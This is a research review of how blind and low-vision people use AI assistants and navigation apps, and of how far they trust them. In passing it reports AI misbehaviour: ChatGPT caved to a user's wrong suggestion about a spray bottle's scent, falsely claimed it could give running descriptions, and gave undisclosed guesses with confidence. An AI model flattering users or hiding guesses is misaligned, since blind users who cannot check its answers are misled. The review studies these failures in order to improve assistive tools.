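Smart glasses free the hand that a cane user would otherwise need for a phone. *Check Now, Can You See It?* (Zeidieh and Seo, 2025) describes how two experienced blind travellers with a little remaining sight spent six months trying assistants that take live video. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, and finished with a three-hour session on a university campus, where they looked for a particular building, a recycling bin and a bus on a particular route. One of their techniques was to hold a hand in front of the camera and ask what it was pointing at. This makes a vague question exact, but someone holding a cane and a phone has no free hand to point with. Zeidieh and Seo found Meta's glasses the most convenient to wear, though Grok and Gemini gave the most accurate answers.

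Keeping a walker's hearing free is harder. For *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people, 14 of whom wanted audio that would leave their ears open to their surroundings. Bone-conduction headphones, which send sound through the bones of the head, do this, but the wearer still has to attend to the words. At home, the woman can listen to the assistant's answer and then the map's, and replay either. On a busy street, each extra answer draws her attention from the sounds she navigates by, and a phone call to the café would do so for longer.

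### Answers that arrive late

Ten of the 15 people told Zhao and colleagues that a delay could make them fail at a task or get hurt when things around them were moving. The researchers then timed three assistants with nine other participants, five with light perception at most and four with low vision. Be My AI needed a photograph for each question, while Doubao and the researchers' own prototype, VIA-Agent, took live video. Everyone made six short walks with each assistant and also used it to find objects, and the delays below cover both tasks.

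| Assistant | Typical delay | Slowest 5% of replies | Directions matching the best path | Walks finished within four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be My AI | 7.4 seconds | over 13.9 seconds | 28.6% | 0 of 54 |
| Doubao | 2.3 seconds | over 7.6 seconds | 64.5% | 41 of 54 |
| VIA-Agent | 2.8 seconds | over 7.9 seconds | 80.1% | 47 of 54 |

The delay runs from the end of the question to the first sound of the reply. At a slow walking pace of one metre per second, a user covers 2.3 metres before a typical Doubao reply begins. For one reply in 20, she covers more than 7.6 metres. A cane reaches only about a metre ahead, so she may well touch an obstacle before she hears about it.

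She then has to listen to the reply. VIA-Agent's replies averaged 28.5 words on one cluttered indoor route, which takes about 11 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute, although many screen-reader users listen faster. With the delay, one answer takes about 14 seconds. By the earlier calculation, checking which door belongs to the café was worth at most 12 seconds, so a second answer of that length would take more time than it saved. Checking the bus stop would still be worthwhile.

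She could allow for the delay by asking sooner, but then she would be asking about more distant things, and the answers may be less accurate. StreetReaderAI's users got the distant playground benches wrong more often than most other things.

Even a prompt answer can take too long to understand. *StreetNav* (2023), which guides pedestrians using street cameras, first announced obstacles by the clock face, such as a car four feet away at one o'clock. A blind or low-vision member of the team needed a few seconds to work out where that was, by which time a walker would have reached the car. The team switched to left, right, front and back. Zheng and colleagues' navigation app, InSight, uses clock directions because most of the five people who answered their questionnaire preferred them. These more precise directions are probably worth the effort when a walker can stand and think about which street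 to take at a complicated junction, but less so for avoiding a car.

Zeidieh and Seo got their best results when they stopped walking to check. They told the assistants in advance what they were looking for and agreed on a phrase, "check now", as the signal to look at the current view. This worked reliably if they stood still, pointed the camera at the target and tilted it up slightly. When they kept walking while checking, the assistants sometimes described what had been in view moments earlier. Zeidieh and Seo suspect that the models sample single frames instead of following the whole video. A traveller can't tell from the description alone whether it is late or wrong, since in both cases it doesn't match what is in front of her.

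### What people did when they doubted an answer

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of people doubting AI information while walking. Six blind people and two with low vision used ChatGPT's live video inside and outside an unfamiliar building, with two researchers beside them for safety. Four of the nine tasks involved handling objects, such as telling spice bottles apart. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, found a lift or stairs and a sheltered bench outdoors, and learned enough about two places to describe them to a friend and a driver.

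ChatGPT answered well when what people asked about was still and clearly in view. Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and all eight participants complained about them. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her when the camera was pointing forward and there was no staircase. It also told people to turn around after they already had. Chang and colleagues don't give an error rate, so these results can't be compared with StreetReaderAI's 86%. They do fit the lower trust in location answers that Be My AI users reported in *Say It My Way*.

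The most common response to doubt was to ask again. One participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it. Another said she kept asking to reassure herself that she was still heading the right way. They had little choice, because ChatGPT responded only when prompted. All eight participants tried and failed to get a running description, even though ChatGPT had told several of them it could give one. One man asked it to tell him when a label came into view, turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. He concluded that it couldn't read the label. If he had been walking and waiting for a warning about steps, he might have taken the same silence to mean that there were no steps.

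Some newer assistants, such as Gemini's Guided Vision, describe the view unprompted as it changes, but they don't necessarily put hazards first. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), major commercial systems still lack a function that interrupts other speech to warn of danger.

Questioning a correct answer could also produce a wrong one. ChatGPT correctly told a woman that the two spray bottles she was holding were grapefruit-scented. When she asked whether the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer to peppermint citrus, and it kept that answer when she asked what the label said. She had suggested the wrong scent herself, so ChatGPT's agreement wasn't evidence that it was right. A traveller who asks "Are you sure it isn't on the left?" runs the same risk.

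The same woman did better when she asked ChatGPT what its answer was based on. She was looking for the lift and facing a wooden door, and ChatGPT told her that the lift should be behind it. When she questioned this, ChatGPT replied that it had assumed so from typical building layouts, and that a sign or a button panel would confirm this. She then knew the answer was a guess, but she couldn't see whether there was a sign. ChatGPT asked most of the participants to check something by eye. Zeidieh and Seo encountered a similar error, in which an assistant confidently placed a lift behind some rubbish bins.

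The people Zhao and colleagues interviewed had noticed similar guesses. All seven who had used AI assistants complained of unreliable answers. One said that the AI "uses the internet to supplement the parts it can't see clearly" without telling her. In the later trial, Doubao often matched what was in the picture with something it had found online instead of the place the participant was heading for. An undisclosed guess is more harmful on the street than at home, because a walker can't check every answer and needs some sign of which ones to stop and check.

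VIA-Agent was designed to give such a sign. Before replying, its model sorts claims by confidence, then states each one plainly, hedges it with a phrase such as "I think", or leaves it out. The plainly stated claims were right 96% of the time and the hedged ones 81%. One participant said that when it wasn't sure, "I know to double-check". About four in five of those checks would have confirmed the answer, but she could focus on the claims most likely to be wrong. The hedging didn't seem to slow people down. On the cluttered indoor route, walks averaged 96 seconds with it and 127 without.

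People also relied on their own senses. One woman with some sight in one eye couldn't make out the glass doors that ChatGPT was directing her to. She asked for another landmark, and ChatGPT told her there was a bright area ahead, so she walked towards the light while listening for people coming in. Another participant supplemented the directions with what he could hear because he thought it was dangerous to depend on them. A third did not really trust ChatGPT and said she would always put her safety above convenience.

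### Walking better and trusting better

Two recent apps let people stop and ask less often as they walk. Both use a phone worn on the chest and open-ear headphones, and both did better than an ordinary map app.

InSight announces the nearest important object every three seconds and gives directions along the route. One mode runs entirely on the phone and relies on satellite positioning. The other sends pictures to a server, which recognises more kinds of object and corrects the walker's position and heading by matching the camera view against OpenStreetMap. In the server mode, the app compares the two sources, so the walker doesn't need a free hand or extra time. In a benchmark, the matching placed the camera within three metres of its true position 74% of the time, and 67% of the time in a city that was not in the training data.

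Zheng and colleagues compared the two InSight modes with Apple Maps in a study of 21 visually impaired cane users. Only three were blind, while eight had severe impairment and ten had low vision. Each person walked three unfamiliar routes of about 300 metres, with five turns and two crossings with traffic lights. With the server mode, 86% of participants stopped within five metres of the destination. Participants gave that mode a usability score of 75 out of 100. The researchers report that both modes beat Apple Maps on every measure, but they don't give the Apple Maps figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

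The design also leaves some doubt about the cause. Every participant used Apple Maps in one area, the phone-only mode in a second and the server mode in a third, so nobody could learn a route with one system and repeat it with another. But if satellite reception happened to be worse in the Apple Maps area, that would have made Apple Maps look worse. The researchers matched the routes for length and complexity, but this only partly reduces the problem.

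The other app, Mobilio, adjusts its beeps to how well each person follows them. Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade of Harvard published the study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2026, under a title that begins *Improving outdoor navigation for people with blindness*. Nine of the 14 participants were blind and five were visually impaired. With Mobilio, they were 13% faster outdoors and touched 41% fewer obstacles on the indoor course than with Google Maps and a cane. Harvard's engineering school reports in *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* that Mobilio guided people to the destination about as reliably as a human guide.

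None of this shows that people trusted either app the right amount. Suppose one traveller follows an app without question, and it is right 90% of the time. Another uses an app that is right 80% of the time, but the traveller catches and corrects half of its mistakes. Both end up in the right place on 90% of their trips, though only the second can spot wrong answers. If the apps got worse, the first traveller would follow every new mistake.

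To study calibration, researchers would have to look at what people do when the app is wrong, but in these trials other people often dealt with the mistakes. Nature Asia reports that users needed about 72% fewer spoken corrections with Mobilio than with Google Maps, but somebody was correcting them in both conditions. Zheng and colleagues counted wrong turns and requests for help, but their listed measures don't include trust or how often people followed a wrong instruction.

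Zhao and colleagues found that trust rose with the accuracy of the directions. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in Be My AI at 3.33, Doubao at 5.11 and VIA-Agent at 6.22. So people could tell a better assistant from a worse one, at least after nine tasks with each. The researchers point out that higher trust doesn't establish calibration.

Participants also seem to have caught individual errors. Only 64.5% of Doubao's directions matched the best path. If each walk had needed just three directions, with no way to recover from a wrong one, about 27% of walks would have succeeded (0.645³), but 76% did. Some of the wrong directions were probably harmless, and Doubao may have corrected others in its next reply. The walkers must have caught the rest, but the study doesn't separate these explanations, and four of the nine walkers had some useful sight.

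### Silence at the crossing

*Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar, 2026) introduces a test with about 67,000 simulated videos of a pedestrian's view. The model being tested should stay silent in 79% of them. It may warn of an obstacle before a junction and announce that the walker is entering or leaving the junction, but it should generally not speak between those points. An unnecessary instruction lowers the model's timing score, even if the instruction is accurate.

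The researchers took this rule from mobility guides, who stay quiet at junctions so travellers can use the skills they learned in training. They also ran a pilot in which guides directed ten blind people over video calls, using brief cues and avoiding numeric distances.

*A Survey of Mobile Computing for the Visually Impaired* (2018) calls crossing a junction the hardest and riskiest part of independent travel, and says a person has to know the layout, the signal pattern, the direction to walk in and when it is safe to start. They can learn the layout, and perhaps the signal pattern, at home and check both against a second source. But they can judge when to start only at the kerb, largely by listening to the traffic.

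This is why even a correct answer can do harm there. In the earlier example, a right answer about crossing saved one minute and an accident lost 43,200. If listening to a sentence masks enough traffic noise to raise the chance of an accident by one in 10,000 (an invented figure), she loses 4.3 minutes on average by listening. That is more than the minute she would save, even if the answer were certain to be right. Listening to a second answer to check the first would double the average loss.

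The models the researchers tested were bad at choosing when to speak. On a timing score that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unnecessary instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.45 from single images and 0.04 from video. The best model not trained for the task scored 0.58, and the best one trained for it scored 0.79. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

The test may also allow too much talk between junctions. In its overall navigation score, 20 instructions a minute is ideal. At an average of 11.6 words per instruction, that is about 230 words a minute, which is faster than most people speak and would leave the user very little quiet in which to notice that the device was wrong.

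In another part of the study, a simulated pedestrian followed every instruction the model gave. It had no cane or hearing to check the instructions against. With the best model, it reached its goal on half of its attempts and had a collision about every 100 seconds. A person using a cane would have felt some of those obstacles and stopped.

The cane is a good final check because it doesn't depend on the phone's map, satellite fix or AI model, so it is unlikely to repeat their mistakes. Chang and colleagues' participants seemed to rely on it this way. In hallways, where they had their canes, they seldom asked ChatGPT about obstacles the cane would find, and asked about lifts and signs instead. Similarly, InSight announces where a traffic light is but not whether it is green, so the walker still decides whether to cross.

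A cane, hearing and training can't replace every check a traveller could make at home. They can keep her from walking into a wall, but she may still not notice that she is on the wrong street, and she may miss some hazards. The man whom Zheng and colleagues accompanied on a walk with BlindSquare nearly fell when he bumped into a parked e-scooter that his cane had missed. He told them he feared carelessly parked scooters most.

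## Why do wrong answers still get through?

The eleven people who tried StreetReaderAI thought it was accurate, giving it median ratings of 6 out of 7 for investigating places and 5.5 for navigation, although several admitted that they couldn't really know. One man said it hadn't given him any invented answers, "as far as I know". Froehlich and colleagues concluded that participants were biased towards trusting the AI even when it was wrong.

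These ratings weren't far off overall, since the AI answered 86% of questions correctly, but participants lacked a way to tell which answers were wrong. All their mistakes on the 20 set questions came from the AI. They had little chance to catch its errors because the researchers had chosen places they didn't know and asked mostly about things that only the pictures could show. The researchers also didn't reveal which answers were right until the end, so participants couldn't learn from their mistakes during the study.

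Froehlich and colleagues suspect that reliable map data raised the ratings. The AI chat presents map facts and its own inferences in the same way, so a user who hears it name the street and the nearest shops correctly may also believe what it says about a bench. Suppose that half of an assistant's answers come from map data and are all right, while the other half are inferred from photographs and are right 80% of the time. Overall it is right 90% of the time, which would just meet the threshold for choosing a bus stop. But if its answer about the stop came from a photograph, that answer has only an 80% chance of being right. Names are also easier to check than benches, so most of the answers a user manages to confirm will be the ones from map data.

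A good first description may make people more likely to trust later answers in the same way. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app running on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's opening descriptions of their photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2% of follow-up questions wrongly and declined another 10.8%, so about a quarter of the answers it gave to those questions were wrong. Participants still rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5.

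### Errors that sound right

The app did worst on text and graphics, where 34.6% of its follow-up answers contained something false. Typical errors were a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose that confused 100 mg with 200 mg. Either number sounds plausible to a listener expecting a dose. Chen, Iyer and Pavel cite research in which blind people were more likely than sighted evaluators to find wrong answers from multimodal models plausible. This is to be expected if only the sighted evaluators could see the picture.

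Answers that are partly right are especially hard to judge. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a survey about AI descriptions of products, blind and low-vision people most often reported descriptions that were accurate but left out something critical. These omissions had an average frequency score of 3.82, compared with 2.66 for descriptions that were completely made up. Omissions may be even more common than that, because people could report only the errors they had noticed.

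On a street, the most believable error may be a wrong "no", which was also StreetReaderAI's most common kind of error. If an assistant wrongly says that a restaurant has no bike rack, the listener has no reason to be surprised, because many restaurants don't have one. She may wonder about a more unusual report even when it is correct, such as StreetReaderAI's report of a dragon in a mural on a restaurant wall.

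Froehlich and colleagues found that the AI seemed just as confident when it was wrong, so its manner didn't reveal its errors either. One participant was impressed by how few questions it couldn't answer. It did decline some questions, but mostly because it had no access to information such as timetables. Those refusals were little guide to whether it would admit that it couldn't make out an object such as a bench.

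Liu and colleagues cite a study in which blind and low-vision people who accepted an object recogniser's answers were almost as certain of the wrong ones as of the right ones.

### Explaining a mismatch away

Listeners can still accept an answer that doesn't fit if they find a reason for it. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. They gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software. Four captions were completely wrong and another four left out something important. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and many captions included the software's level of confidence.

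A tweet from Hillary Clinton said that some people might believe "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking on stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A 56-year-old participant decided that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would make sense of the tweet. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described someone holding a tennis racquet. One man suggested that the player might be gay. Another said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball.

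The woman who imagined the older skateboarder had said she trusted the captions only 50% and always had her daughter check a picture before she shared it. But she then said she would probably have shared this one. If the researchers had only interviewed her, they would have counted her as careful.

MacLeod and colleagues followed this with an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired people each judged ten captioned tweets. Overall trust averaged 3.9 out of 5. People noticed when a caption clashed with its tweet, but this only slightly lowered their ratings of how well it helped them understand the picture, from 3.9 out of 5 for captions that fitted to 3.6 for those that clashed. All four clashing captions were at least partly wrong. One described a horse in a green field under a tweet about an alligator on a golf course.

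Twitter may make people too forgiving of wrong captions, because its users often post odd pictures as jokes, and sharing the wrong one causes only some embarrassment. The captions also came from software far cruder than today's. But a traveller can explain away a mismatch just as easily on a street. If the assistant describes a bakery where she remembers a bank, she can suppose that the bank has moved. She may be right. When StreetReaderAI described a garage that one man no longer had, he worked out that the photograph was old.

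When an answer clashes with what a user expects, how much she should doubt it depends on how often right answers also clash. Suppose an assistant is right 86% of the time, and 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones clash with her expectations. Out of 1,000 answers, 86 right ones and 84 wrong ones will clash, so an answer that clashes has only about an even chance of being right. If she always finds a way to explain the clash, she will keep treating the answer as 86% likely to be right.

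A wrong first answer can also be hard to correct. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) describes an earlier study in which a computer vision system's mistakes misled blind users so badly that even human help couldn't fully repair their understanding. A traveller who already pictures the café on the wrong corner may interpret a passer-by's directions to match that picture.

### Blaming the photograph

Blind users often blame themselves when an answer is plainly wrong. The six blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* tended to blame minor errors on their own aim or lighting. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. The skateboard participant reacted similarly when a caption left it uncertain whether a plate held pasta and broccoli, asking "How bad is that picture…?"

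Users who blame their own photographs for wrong answers are often right, since poor photographs did cause many of the failures in *Say It My Way*. But a poor photograph explains only why a model can't read a label, not why it answers anyway instead of reporting that the label is unreadable. Users who blame every error on their photographs learn to take better ones, but they don't learn to recognize when the app has made up an answer.

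People with some sight can make a similar mistake about an app's settings. One participant in *NavSight in the Wild* switched the app's highlighting from solid colour to outlines and concluded that the app was recognising more objects. She may only have been seeing the objects better because the outlines didn't cover them.

The six interviews were mainly about items such as cans, clothes and documents, so it is less certain how much people blame themselves when they travel. A walker who points her own phone at a junction has the same reason to doubt her aim. StreetReaderAI uses pictures from Google's cars, so its users don't aim a camera, but they could still think they had turned the wrong way.

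### Not asking, and having no choice

Wrong answers also get through because many users don't wonder whether the answer is right. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* covers twelve blind people and the camera apps they used regularly, a total of 20 person-app pairs. In nine pairs, the person never checked the app's output. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," one said. In six, the person said they had never encountered an error, though the researchers note that some errors may have gone unnoticed. One woman learned that her text reader had made mistakes only because sighted people told her.

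People asked NaviNote 605 questions, and Chen and colleagues report one case in which a participant accepted a fabricated answer, which was about who a statue depicted. The number is this low mostly because NaviNote seldom made things up. This was its only hallucination, and the researchers don't report how many of its other wrong answers people believed. Another participant, unsure who the statue was, left a note in the app asking other users to find out.

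People also followed NaviNote when its tracking drifted, although the researchers had told them to use its instructions only as an extra reference and to walk as they normally would. One participant said its clear directions built up trust, but the directions were just as clear when the tracking was wrong.

Blind people sometimes rely on an answer because they have no other information. One of MacLeod and colleagues' participants said of the captions, "I have to trust them". For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) drove 16 blind and low-vision people around Brisbane in small groups to discuss self-driving vehicles, and heard the same about travel. Participants spoke of "blind faith", and one said, "We hand over trust to somebody else every day". They were used to getting into cars with drivers they couldn't see, so a car with no driver seemed less strange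 to them than they thought it would to sighted people.

This carries over to navigation apps only in part. People who use the apps also have to act on information they can't check. But a person drove the vehicle in the study, and the participants knew it, so they never had to trust a machine with their lives. A passenger also can't do much once the car is moving, whereas a pedestrian can stop after any instruction, feel around with her cane or turn back.

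People in that position may look more trusting than they are. The earlier 90% threshold for the bus stop applied when the woman could find the right stop another way by spending five more minutes. If nobody is around and she must choose between two stops, her only alternative is to guess, so she should follow any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. She might have serious doubts about an answer that is 80% likely to be right and still follow it, and an observer would see only that she hadn't checked it.

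### How often errors do harm

The best figures on harm come from the survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire*. Between July and October 2025, 1,735 US adults answered the survey. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%).

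These figures cover visual description in general, and reading text was the most common use, so they don't measure how often people get lost. They also don't measure the risk of harm per description. Among blind and low-vision users, 51% used AI descriptions at least daily, compared with 9% of sighted users. If daily users get 30 descriptions a month, weekly users four and everyone else one, the average blind or low-vision user gets nearly four times as many as the average sighted user. Blind and low-vision users were less than two and a half times as likely to report harm, so on this rough estimate they may be hurt less often per description.

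Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two other reasons for the gap. Blind users can't confirm a description by looking, and some use AI for riskier tasks, such as reading financial or medical information. The 21% could also be too low, because people can't report mistakes they never noticed.

Someone had caught each of the errors that respondents described. When an AI tool misread a tax form, a person checked it and prevented a serious filing mistake. Another respondent asked about the directions on a tube of medicated cream, heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", and knew at once that this was wrong. If the AI had told them to apply the cream twice a day when the label said four times, they would probably have believed it.

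### Too trusting, or practised sceptics?

Researchers disagree about whether blind users trust AI too readily. MacLeod and colleagues' results support the view that they do, and Chen, Iyer and Pavel cite a study in which blind people found only about half of an object recogniser's errors.

The other view is that blind people are used to questioning what AI tells them. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision people treated AI descriptions with "calibrated skepticism", and one caught a measurement error because they already knew the subject. The people interviewed for *Everyday Uncertainty* also expected AI to make mistakes. One of the six participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scans a can's barcode, then checks whether the AI's description matches. Another takes three or four pictures from different angles: "If it says 'bottle' three times,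 then I believe it."

Trust also seems to roughly follow accuracy. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela's team, only 32% of an older app's descriptions were fully accurate, and users rated their trust at 2.43 out of 4. If both scales start at 1, that is 48% of the way up the scale, compared with 69% for the later app's 3.76 out of 5. The older app's lower rating suggests that users didn't simply trust whatever a computer told them.

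Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks researchers chose. Participants in *Say It My Way* generally checked text less often than locations or descriptions, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found the most errors in text and graphics. The same person could therefore be sceptical when an AI tells them where a door is, but too trusting when it reads them the sign beside it.

*Say It My Way* cites earlier reports that new users tend to accept answers without checking until they learn what kinds of mistakes are common. One of MacLeod and colleagues' participants lost confidence within a single session after hearing what some of the pictures really showed. But people learn only from the errors they discover. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants were all expert users of such apps, and they still called the app trustworthy even though about a quarter of its follow-up answers were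 wrong.

As models improve, users will have fewer chances to learn from the errors they notice. If a user notices half of an assistant's errors, she will notice an error in one of every ten answers when it is right 80% of the time, but in only about one of every 67 when it is right 97% of the time. She will be misled much less often, but she will also know less about the kinds of errors it makes.

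The choice of method probably explains most of the remaining difference between studies. In an interview, people can describe only the mistakes they caught. If someone caught 50 errors and missed 50, a researcher who knows the right answers can also count the missed ones. Interviews therefore tend to make people look sceptical, while tests tend to make them look gullible, especially when the tests don't let people check answers as they normally would, by using touch, local knowledge or help from relatives.

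Many blind users doubt AI in general and check important answers when they can, but they still believe many plausible wrong answers that they can't check. Being more suspicious in general wouldn't help them much with those, because they still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

### When doubt is the mistake

Doubting every answer also leads people to reject some right ones. If a wary traveller uses the assistant that is right 80% of the time, she might reject half of its wrong answers but also a quarter of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, she would then act on 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. At the café door, where a right answer saves five minutes and a wrong one loses five, she gains 250 minutes. Someone who followed every answer would gain 300, so she is too wary here. At the bus stop, where a right answer still saves five minutes but a wrong one loses 45, she loses 150 minutes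 and the trusting traveller loses 500. Both would do better to find the stop another way, so even the wary traveller is not wary enough there.

NaviNote's trial included one failure from following wrong directions and one from abandoning directions that could have worked. Sixteen people tried to reach a spot about 30 metres away, once with NaviNote and once with TapTapSee, which describes photographs. Fourteen succeeded with NaviNote and six with TapTapSee, so following NaviNote's directions was usually right. Of the two who failed with NaviNote, one followed directions that had drifted. The other mistook a similar object nearby for the destination and stopped following the directions.

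Researchers have paid less attention to the second kind of mistake, ignoring a right answer. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey reports how many people were hurt by a wrong answer, but not how many missed out because they ignored a right one. Such losses are harder to notice, since a person who stays at home never learns that the route would have worked. The respondent who heard the directions about tablets decided not to use AI for such tasks for now and to confirm with a person. That makes sense for medicine, but they would lose useful help if they also stopped asking AI about bus stops.

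Liu and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people said that if a navigation aid made an error, they would put it away without working out whether it was at fault. Some might not travel at all. One Brisbane participant said that after a bad experience or two with drivers, he would ask himself, "do I really need to go out today".

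## How can a navigation aid show how reliable its answer is?

A warning helps a traveller if wrong answers are more likely to carry it than right ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about bus stops, gets 80 right and marks 20 of its answers as doubtful. If 12 of the marked answers are wrong, 72 of the 80 unmarked answers are right. That is 90%, just enough for the woman on her way to the café to act on them. If the assistant had marked 20 answers at random, only about four of them would be wrong, and about 80% of the unmarked answers would be right, the same as without warnings.

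Trust ratings don't show this difference. A more pleasant voice might make her trust all 100 answers more, and she would then miss more buses.

### Higher trust in a robot guide

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examines how spoken explanations affect trust in a four-legged robot guide dog. Twelve people held the robot's handle as it led them along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. A language model turned the robot's sensor data into phrases of about eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right."

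Each person made six trips, two with each of three versions of the explanations. The first version described only obstacles, every three seconds. The second also used the robot's planned route, so it could announce turns. The third did the same every two seconds and used more camera frames. After each trip, participants used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the explanations on seven items and their trust in the robot on 14.

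People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, with a correlation of 0.949 (1 would be perfect). The version that included the route and spoke every three seconds did best, averaging 3.74 for satisfaction and 3.81 for trust. The more talkative version averaged 3.26 and 3.49, though the difference in trust was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of the correlation may come from people who rate everything generously, since the same person rated both satisfaction and trust after each trip.

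The researchers did not vary the robot's accuracy, so the study can't show whether good explanations helped people tell right announcements from wrong ones. The two versions that used the route, including the one participants trusted most, sometimes announced turns that weren't there. One sighted participant noticed a mismatch and was less satisfied, but the two blind or visually impaired participants, one of whom said "It wasn't guessing," both said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite.

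The robot did give people one thing to test by announcing its movements before making them, and participants trusted it more when the movements followed. If it announces a right turn but walks straight on, the person holding the handle can feel the mistake. This only lets them check whether the robot does what it announced, not whether there was a chair in the way.

### Putting doubt into words

An assistant can also say how sure it is. The best measurements of how people respond to such wording come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 301 members of the general public online in the United States and had them judge written answers to exam and trivia questions.

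In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's usual explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. People overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions, where the two models were right only 50% and 55% of the time.

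The researchers scored how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but that information didn't reach the people reading them.

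In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. People were more confident when the opening words expressed more confidence and when the explanation was longer. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence.

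The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people made estimates that were closer to the truth and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for matching wording to confidence, but it is a simulation, because nobody used an assistant whose wording always matched.

Better judgement did not lead to better decisions in this study. When people overruled the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most people didn't know the subject and had no other information to use. Similarly, "I'm not sure" is useful to a traveller who can ring the café, but much less useful if she is alone on an unfamiliar street and has to choose which way to go.

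These models are old, and the questions were not about streets. The findings about readers will probably stay valid longer than the findings about models. For walking, the best evidence still comes from VIA-Agent, a prototype by Zhao and colleagues. Its plain statements were right 96% of the time and its hedged ones 81%. By the thresholds used earlier, a traveller could follow both kinds at the café door, but at the bus stop she should follow only the plain ones and check the hedged ones.

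This fails if the model is confident when it is wrong. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a study of 13 publicly available models by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh. They based their tests on a survey of blind and visually impaired people, and deliberately included pictures and videos that didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Researcher Anders Søgaard said that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The researchers did not test live navigation, but if current models do the same with street scenes, they will leave hedges out of the answers that need them most.

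Hedging some claims can also make the remaining errors more convincing. A participant in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's *Surfacing Variations* study thought a chart description was very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", but the description was among the worst in the study for factual errors. The 4% of VIA-Agent's unhedged statements that were wrong could mislead its users in the same way.

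### Showing where models disagree

Many companies don't give app developers access to a model's internal confidence. A single confidence figure would also poorly represent a long description in which most claims are right and one is wrong. Chen, Iyer and Pavel therefore compared several descriptions of the same picture and showed people where the descriptions differed.

One program collects nine descriptions, three from each of three models. Another model splits them into single facts and groups the facts about the same thing. When facts in a group conflict, it joins them with "or", as in a coffee table with a "marble or glass or wood top". A shorter summary lists where the models' descriptions agree, where they conflict and what appears in only one model's descriptions.

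Each of the 15 participants examined three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined description and summary. They flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with a single description, but the flagged claims included unsupported ones and matters of opinion. Of the claims that were wrong, they caught 7 with single descriptions, 42 with the list and 63 with the summary.

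Participants rated the reliability of the descriptions at 5.78 out of 7 with a single description, 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the summary. This drop alone is no better evidence than the rise in trust in the robot study, since a stern warning about AI might also lower ratings. The flagged claims are more convincing, because people identified particular errors and a smaller share of their flags were false alarms.

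This evidence still has two gaps. All nine pictures were difficult, so the descriptions mostly deserved lower ratings, and the study doesn't show whether people would keep trusting good descriptions of easy pictures. The researchers counted the errors that people flagged but not the ones they missed, so the share they missed is unknown.

Some of the false alarms came from treating an omission as a disagreement. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Similarly, when describing a street, one model might mention a bench that the other two leave out. An app could avoid some of these false alarms by asking each model whether there is a bench before reporting a disagreement.

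A mistake that all the models make is more dangerous, because the summary lists it under the agreements. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about whatever appeared there.

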